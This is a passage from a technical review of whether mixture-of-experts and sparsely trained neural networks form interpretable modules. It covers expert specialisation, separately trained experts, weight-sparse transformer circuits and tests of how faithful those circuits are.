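Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, propose that each expert handles a collection of small, unrelated topics. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, many of which a person can interpret. For each expert, they found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it. They also grouped descriptions of all the features by meaning into about 50 clusters. If an expert had a single subject, its 20 features would all fall into one cluster, while 20 random features would fall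 into about 16.6 clusters. The average was 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, so an expert's features were more closely related than random ones but far from covering a single subject.

Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons why a single expert may handle several unrelated subjects. First, unrelated subjects seldom occur together, so they can share an expert without interfering with each other. Second, load balancing discourages specialisation by subject. If the load-balancing penalty is calculated over only a few documents at a time, and those happen to be about medicine, the router has to spread medical text over all the experts.

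Other papers do find experts associated with subjects. *What Gets Activated* (2026) tests such experts by changing the router's weights. In a DeepSeek model, accuracy on mathematics was 87 per cent when the experts associated with mathematics were given more weight and 81 per cent when they were given less. The figures were 82 and 78 per cent in Mixtral, and 82 and 80 per cent in a Qwen model. The experts evidently contribute something to mathematics, but the effects are small, and a double dissociation would also require different experts to have a separate effect on a second subject.

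A study of single neurons partly reconciles these findings. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured each neuron's contribution to its layer's output, taking into account the weight that the router gives its expert. They did this in six models for nine kinds of text, including chat, medicine, code and Chinese, and picked out the top 6.25 per cent of neurons for each. Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58 to 74 per cent of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15 to 24 per cent. Random sets would share 6.25 per cent.

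The neurons for a subject were spread unevenly over many experts. On average, 13 to 23 per cent of experts held an unusually large share of the neurons specific to a given kind of text, and together they held 66 to 83 per cent of those neurons. Routers also tended to send more of that text to those experts. An expert can therefore specialise measurably in medicine even though most of what it does is something else. The groups of neurons depend on more than subject, since multiple-choice and free-form versions of the same kind of content shared only about 35 per cent of their top neurons.

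### Training experts to be separable

If experts were modules for subjects, a model could keep only its biology experts and still answer biology questions. Wang and colleagues tested this on their standard model by keeping only the experts that the router used most for each subject. Accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points with a quarter of the experts left, and by about 15 with an eighth left. A more elaborate way of choosing the experts did not prevent the sharp decline.

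They then trained a model, EMO, with one added constraint. For each document, the router averages its probabilities over all the tokens and picks a pool of experts with the highest averages. It must then choose each token's eight experts from that pool. The size of the pool varies at random, so that the model learns to work with few experts as well as many. The documents don't need subject labels, because the method relies only on most documents sticking to one subject.

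EMO lost about 1 percentage point when using only a quarter of its experts and 3 when using an eighth. Its clusters of tokens corresponded to subjects such as health and US politics. Wang and colleagues had to balance the experts' workload over many documents, because balancing it over a few conflicted with the pools. This supports Lasy and colleagues' second explanation, but wider balancing is probably not enough by itself, because the standard model also seems to have used it.

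The full EMO model performed about as well as a standard model of the same size, though it scored slightly lower on four of the five groups of tests. On school mathematics problems, it scored 12.0 per cent against the standard model's 13.9. Making the experts modular therefore let the model work with only a small part of them, but did not make it better overall. The standard model performed about as well without this ability, which is good evidence that standard mixtures of experts do not owe their performance to modularity. The tests covered general ability, so they do not show whether EMO is better at new combinations of familiar skills.

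### Experts trained apart

A stricter test is to train the experts separately and see whether they work together. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, designed a method that lets organisations contribute to a model without handing over their data. They first trained a dense model with 7 billion parameters on public text. Each data owner then copies this model's feed-forward networks to make a new expert, places the copy beside the original, and trains only the copy and its row of the router's matrix. The row starts as an average representation of the owner's documents. The combined model contains all the experts side by side, with their rows stacked into one router matrix.

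The frozen original gives every expert the same fixed interface to learn. This makes the experts interchangeable, much like the replaceable language and task modules that Pfeiffer and colleagues describe. In a trial with four experts, the combined model averaged 46.7 across the tests, while a version whose experts had trained without the frozen original averaged 38.8. On mathematics, the scores were 51.5 and 19.3.

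The final model had eight experts, one for public text and seven for areas such as news, code and academic papers. It had 37 billion parameters, of which 20 billion were active. Its average score over 31 tasks was 52.4, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone and 47.6 for the best earlier method of combining separately trained models. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but hardly changed its performance on the other tasks. One expects this selective damage from a module, though it is not a double dissociation.

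In the four-expert trial, the separately trained version with some extra router training on public text averaged 47.8, below the 51.5 of an ordinary mixture of experts trained jointly on all the data with twice the compute. With equal compute, and so half the data, the joint model averaged 46.3. As with the designed modules of earlier experiments, people decided what each expert in FlexOlmo was for.

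### Functional groups without experts

Dense language models also show signs of a division of labour. *Neuronal Group Communication for Efficient Neural Representation* (Pei, Huang and Wang, 2025) summarises studies in which only a small fraction of a transformer's feed-forward neurons respond strongly to any given input, and neurons with similar functions tend to be active together. Salatiello counts induction heads as emergent modules. These are attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the model more likely to predict the token that followed it, which helps the model continue a repeated pattern.

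The ablation experiments on motion and colour showed that neurons that are active together do not necessarily do a separate job, so interventions give stronger evidence. Bushnaq and colleagues, for example, found that a small language model could predict text moderately well with a small fraction of its pieces. Dense models therefore seem to use different parts for different inputs, but there is little evidence yet that these parts form a few large modules with narrow interfaces.

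### Is scale enough?

If useful structure forms by itself, designers may not need to build it in. The best support for this view comes from Redhardt and colleagues, who found that plain networks handle new combinations once they have enough neurons and enough varied training tasks. They also found that generalisation did not suffer when a few components were much more common than the rest in the training data, but dropped noticeably when a few were rare. They suggest that a network can memorise the handful of tasks in which a rare component appears.

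Researchers found a related pattern in four large image generators. They asked each for unusual combinations, such as a panda that has melons for eyes and wears a Hawaiian shirt, and tried to read the requested components from the model's hidden activations. The generators succeeded more often on the kinds of request whose components were easier to read. Across kinds of request, this readability accounted for 49 to 76 per cent of the variation in success. The correlation does not show that readable components cause success, since easier requests could improve both readability and success.

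One objection to relying on scale is that it wastes data. Salatiello points out that an above-average reader would need 5,000 to 50,000 years to read the text used to train a current language model, and argues from the "no free lunch" theorem that efficient learning requires designs suited to particular problems. According to the theorem, no learning method is best across all possible problems. This implies that a learner needs some built-in assumptions, but not that they must take the form of modules. Redhardt and colleagues accept that architecture affects how much data a network needs, and report that transformers needed fewer training tasks than fully connected networks. The attention mechanism in transformers is also a built-in structure, but it does not assign a part of the network to each sub-task.

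A more serious reply is that nobody has a full list of the components of ordinary text, so nobody can make sure that training includes them in enough combinations. Redhardt and colleagues could do so because they knew every component of their synthetic tasks. More text may not help unless it also adds new combinations, as *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* found for images. Redhardt and colleagues' networks also received fresh examples throughout training and a full description of each task, whereas a user's request is often ambiguous.

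Older results on language models do not settle the matter, because the effect of scale depended on how the model learned the task, and current models are far larger and trained differently. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a 2022 study of models that translated sentences into formal queries. After fine-tuning, larger models were no better, or even worse, at new combinations, but they did improve on smaller ones when the models learned from examples in the prompt.

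It is hard to attribute the success of today's largest models to either scale alone or modularity, because many of them have built-in experts, but those experts mostly fail the tests for modules. Separating the two explanations would require training a dense model, a standard mixture of experts and a model like EMO on the same text, with chosen combinations of skills left out, and comparing how much text each needs before it can handle those combinations.

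## Are modular networks easier to interpret?

The claim that modular networks are easier to interpret combines three claims: one can study each part on its own, each part does something a person can name, and changing a part has predictable effects. All three are true of the digit-readers in the hand-designed solution to the two-digit task. For example, flipping a parity bit predictably switches the answer.

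Definitions of modularity often require parts to be both separate and meaningful. *NeurCAM* (2024), for example, repeats Murdoch and colleagues' definition, under which a model is modular if a user can interpret a meaningful portion of it independently of the rest. But training can produce either property without the other. Saha and colleagues distinguish their search for subspaces with separate functions from the search for features that a person can name.

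### Modules one can see

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, proposed brain-inspired modular training, which is meant to make modules visible in a diagram of the network. They give every neuron a position in space and add a penalty to the loss,

λ Σ d|w|,

where w is a connection's weight, d is its length and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If all lengths were equal, this would be an ordinary L1 penalty. Because long connections cost more, neurons that exchange signals tend to end up close together. Now and then the program also swaps two neurons in the same layer if that lowers the penalty, which doesn't change what the network computes.

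Liu and colleagues trained one network on two unrelated formulas, y₁ = x₂² + sin(πx₄) and y₂ = (x₁ + x₃)³, and it split into two visibly separate parts, one for each formula. They judged readability by eye and did not score it. They describe the loss in performance as modest or absent. Accuracy fell from 98.5 to 98.0 per cent on MNIST and stayed at 100 per cent on three simpler classification tasks. But the error on three sets of formulas rose by factors of about 1.3, 8 and 11, though from very low values.

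Identifying a network's modules does not explain how they work together. A network that learned addition modulo 59 had three branches, which Liu and colleagues compare to voters in a majority vote. Removing one branch reduced accuracy from 100 per cent to between 15 and 34 per cent. If each branch could usually produce the right answer on its own, the remaining two would have been more accurate than that, so each branch probably supplies only part of the evidence.

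*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends the penalty to reinforcement learning and adds methods for extracting the modules and finding out what they do.

### Separate clusters without separate jobs

Filan and colleagues had trained networks to form separable clusters with little loss of accuracy, and hoped that this would make them easier to interpret. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, tested whether it does. They divided the neurons on each side of a weight matrix into four groups and rewarded the network for a high value of

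C = (sum of squared weights within groups) / (sum of all squared weights).

With four groups, C is about 0.25 if the weights are spread evenly and 1 if the groups do not interact. The groups were arbitrary, so training had to fit the computation to them. Training did this completely in a small transformer, which still solved modular addition perfectly.

Golechha and colleagues then switched off one group at a time, or all but one. In an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, one group was necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks. But groups in a network trained without the reward also specialised in particular classes. Golechha and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma, a language model, on chemistry questions. Its groups hardly specialised in any category of question, with or without the reward, and the model trained with the reward performed worse. So researchers can separate the groups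 in a layer almost completely and still find no distinct function for each one.

Golechha, Cope and Schoots were more optimistic in an earlier paper, *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (2024), which Golechha withdrew in July 2025.

The reward did make circuits smaller. A circuit is the part of a network that a particular task needs. On CIFAR-10, circuits in the ordinary network had on average 61 per cent more parameters than those in the divided one. Only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 parameters connected different groups, so deleting those connections cannot explain the difference, and the rest of the network must have changed too. Circuits can therefore shrink without the groups becoming more specialised.

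### Transformers with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code with the usual loss, but limited the number of connections. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the others to zero, gradually reducing the number kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. This limits how many other neurons each neuron can receive input from or influence, without forcing neurons into groups.

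They measured interpretability by the size of the circuits for 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask to remove as many neurons and similar small components as possible while the rest still did the task well. They froze each removed component at its average activation and counted the remaining connections. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss.

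Part of this difference comes from how it is measured. The mask removes whole neurons rather than single connections, so if ten neurons in a dense model take input from ten others, all 100 connections between them are counted, even if only a few matter. A sparse model also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an equally capable dense one, both to train and to run.

Some of the circuits are easy to follow. In the circuit that closes strings, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The main components of this circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them.

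Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and applies a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that long lists would cause errors, because two open brackets produce a tenth of the average over 100 tokens that they do over ten. The full model did close long nested lists with too few brackets. It also closed a simple list with too many when a preceding comment contained unmatched opening brackets. Correctly predicting errors on new inputs is stronger evidence for an explanation than giving each neuron a plausible name.

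However, this circuit is much harder to isolate. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and some less important components that the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance. They chose the three circuits they studied in detail for their apparent simplicity, and a researcher needed about a day for each.

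### Are experts easier to interpret than ordinary layers?

Gao and colleagues suggest combining sparse weights with a mixture of experts, partly because experts may themselves make a model easier to interpret. Ordinary networks are often hard to interpret because many of their neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. A neuron might be active for both legal citations and cake recipes. If each expert handles fewer kinds of text, its neurons may have fewer meanings.

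*The Expert Strikes Back* tests this in 12 models with 58 concepts, including parts of speech and features of computer code. For each concept, it trains a simple classifier on only the k neurons whose average activation differs most between tokens with and without the concept. In the experts, a single neuron was often nearly enough to identify a concept. Dense layers usually needed several neurons and gave much worse results with only one.

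The difference was larger in models that run a smaller share of their experts. Neurons in Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts, were less clear-cut than those in a Qwen model that runs about 6 per cent. Total size does not explain the result, since OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters with about 1 billion active, did better than a dense 7-billion-parameter model from the same family.

Two choices in the method favour experts. The study gave each expert's classifiers only the tokens that the router had sent to that expert, so the router had already done some of the sorting. It also kept the best result from any layer and, in mixtures of experts, from any expert in that layer. A layer with 128 experts has 128 chances to contain a good neuron, while a dense layer has one. The test also measures only indirectly how many concepts share a neuron. A neuron can identify legal citations well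 and still respond to recipes if the test examples include few recipes.

The study then used a language model to describe whole experts. The model read the 20 passages in which an expert contributed most and wrote a one-sentence description of that expert. A second language model used the description to distinguish passages in which the expert was active from passages in which other experts were active. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed passages and false alarms. One expert specialised in the administrative geography of Iran, and another in the rules of role-playing games.

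These labels are based on the passages in which an expert contributes most. This may be why they look tidier than the mixture of topics that Lasy and colleagues found by predicting when the router would choose an expert. A label can accurately describe an expert's strongest contributions but leave out much of what else it does.

The descriptions also predicted some of the experts' effects. The researchers took 30 experts from OLMoE and had a language model write sentences in which each expert should promote a particular word. In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to that word. When a sentence was written for a different expert, the router left the expert unselected in 80 per cent of cases. The researchers call this causal evidence, but they estimated each expert's contribution with a linear approximation and did not remove the expert. They also did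 not test parts of a dense model, so the results don't show that experts are more predictable than those parts.

Designers can also train networks directly for interpretability. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) changes the router to favour experts whose activations are easier to interpret. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) finds that, in toy models, experts with more single-meaning features generally run less often on arbitrary inputs, but much more often when one of their features is present.

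### Where the computation can hide

A penalty affects only the connections it covers, so training may move the computation to other connections. In Golechha and colleagues' image classifier, the groups could still exchange information through any layer the reward did not cover. Liu and colleagues' diagrams include every connection, but the lines for the weakest ones are too thin to see. A thousand connections with a weight of 0.001 can together add as much to a neuron's input as one with a weight of 1.

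Gao and colleagues' method largely avoids this problem because it applies to all the weights and makes most of them exactly zero. The forum post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* calls this certainty the method's big advantage. But a sparse network can still pack more information into each activation. In the bracket circuit, for example, one channel represents nesting depth by how strongly it activates, so an explanation has to cover the strength of the activation as well as when it occurs. In circuits for more complex tasks, some concepts are still spread over several components that also do other jobs.

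A small circuit may also work differently from the full model. Gao and colleagues train the mask to do well on the task with few components, and that objective doesn't require the circuit to reach its answers the way the full model does. They found that removing the circuit from the full model severely harms performance, so the model needs those components, but it may combine them with others that the mask removed. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicates their main results and presents evidence that the circuits misrepresent the model's computation.

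Tools for interpreting ordinary models have a similar problem. A cross-layer transcoder is a helper network that replaces parts of a model with more readable features. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests this approach on a toy model whose circuits are known. The transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step rules that gave the same answers.

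The long-list experiment is a partial reply, because Gao and colleagues tested that prediction on the full model. Their explanation of the bracket circuit evidently describes something the full model does, even if the circuit is incomplete. They acknowledge that their ablations are an imperfect test and that small circuits are not necessarily understandable to people.

### From small models to large ones

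Commenting on the AI Alignment Forum post that announced the work (leogao, 2025), Daniel Kokotajlo asked how it could scale to larger circuits, such as those for a model's high-level goals. Gao and colleagues had found that widening a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its performance and its interpretability, but they had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes this as a challenge. Training a leading model this way is too expensive to be practical, and Gao and colleagues also think capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

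They propose using sparse models to study dense ones instead. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense model, with simple maps, called bridges, that translate activations between the two. They changed the sparse model's "type of quotation mark" signal from double to single and used a bridge to transfer the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A second edit, meant to make the dense model end a line with a colon, had a weaker effect in the intended direction. The long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, so at least one weakness found in a sparse model was not specific to sparse weights.

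Ordinary models may also be easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the feed-forward neurons of ordinary language models give circuits as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoder features. But Gao and colleagues cite a circuit built from such features that has thousands of components and hundreds of thousands of connections, so being equally sparse does not make an ordinary model easy to understand.

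### Predicting the effect of a change

A direct test would compare a modular and a monolithic network that perform equally well. People or an automated tool would study each network for the same length of time, then predict what would change and what would stay the same after certain edits, such as removing a part or reversing its output. The edits should be random, because researchers who choose their own examples tend to pick the parts they understand. No study seems to have done all of this.

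The closest work is Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026). They remove a single weight and record where the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes a short computer program that describes when the weight matters. For example, one weight in Gao and colleagues' model matters at the words "import" and "from".

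To test a rule, they remove the weight everywhere except where the rule applies. If L is the increase in the loss when the weight is missing everywhere, and L_rule is the increase that remains when the weight is present only where the rule applies, then

recovery = 1 − L_rule / L.

They also restore the weight only where the rule does not apply. A rule passes if restoring the weight where the rule applies recovers at least 75 per cent of the damage, restoring it elsewhere recovers at most 25 per cent, and the rule applies to no more than half of the text. Without the last two conditions, the rule "always" would pass for every weight. Restoring the "import" weight where its rule applies recovered all the damage, and restoring it elsewhere recovered none.

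These are the percentages of nonzero weights with a rule that passed. The last column counts only weights whose rules did reliably well over ten further samples of text:

| Model | Same text | New text | Reliable over ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

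Drori's two models are the best comparison because they have the same architecture and were trained on the same simple stories. The share of weights with reliable rules was about six times as large in the sparse model as in the other. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the percentages by up to about 30 points, but not the order of the four models.

Even in the sparse models, most nonzero weights had no reliable rule. Some of these weights may have a simple role that the rules could not express, since the rules refer only to nearby tokens and cannot easily describe meaning. The rules also predict when removing a weight matters, but not how the output will change. Models with the same architecture can still differ in performance, and the dense model may use its weights to compute more.

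Single weights are also a poor unit for dense models, where each weight usually has a tiny effect and an identifiable function may involve thousands of them. Parameter decomposition looks for larger components partly for this reason. The result is therefore about sparse connections, and only indirectly about modules. The same procedure could test a whole expert or cluster by writing a rule for when it matters, removing it wherever the rule doesn't apply, and comparing the effect with that of doing the same to an equally large group of neurons in a dense model.
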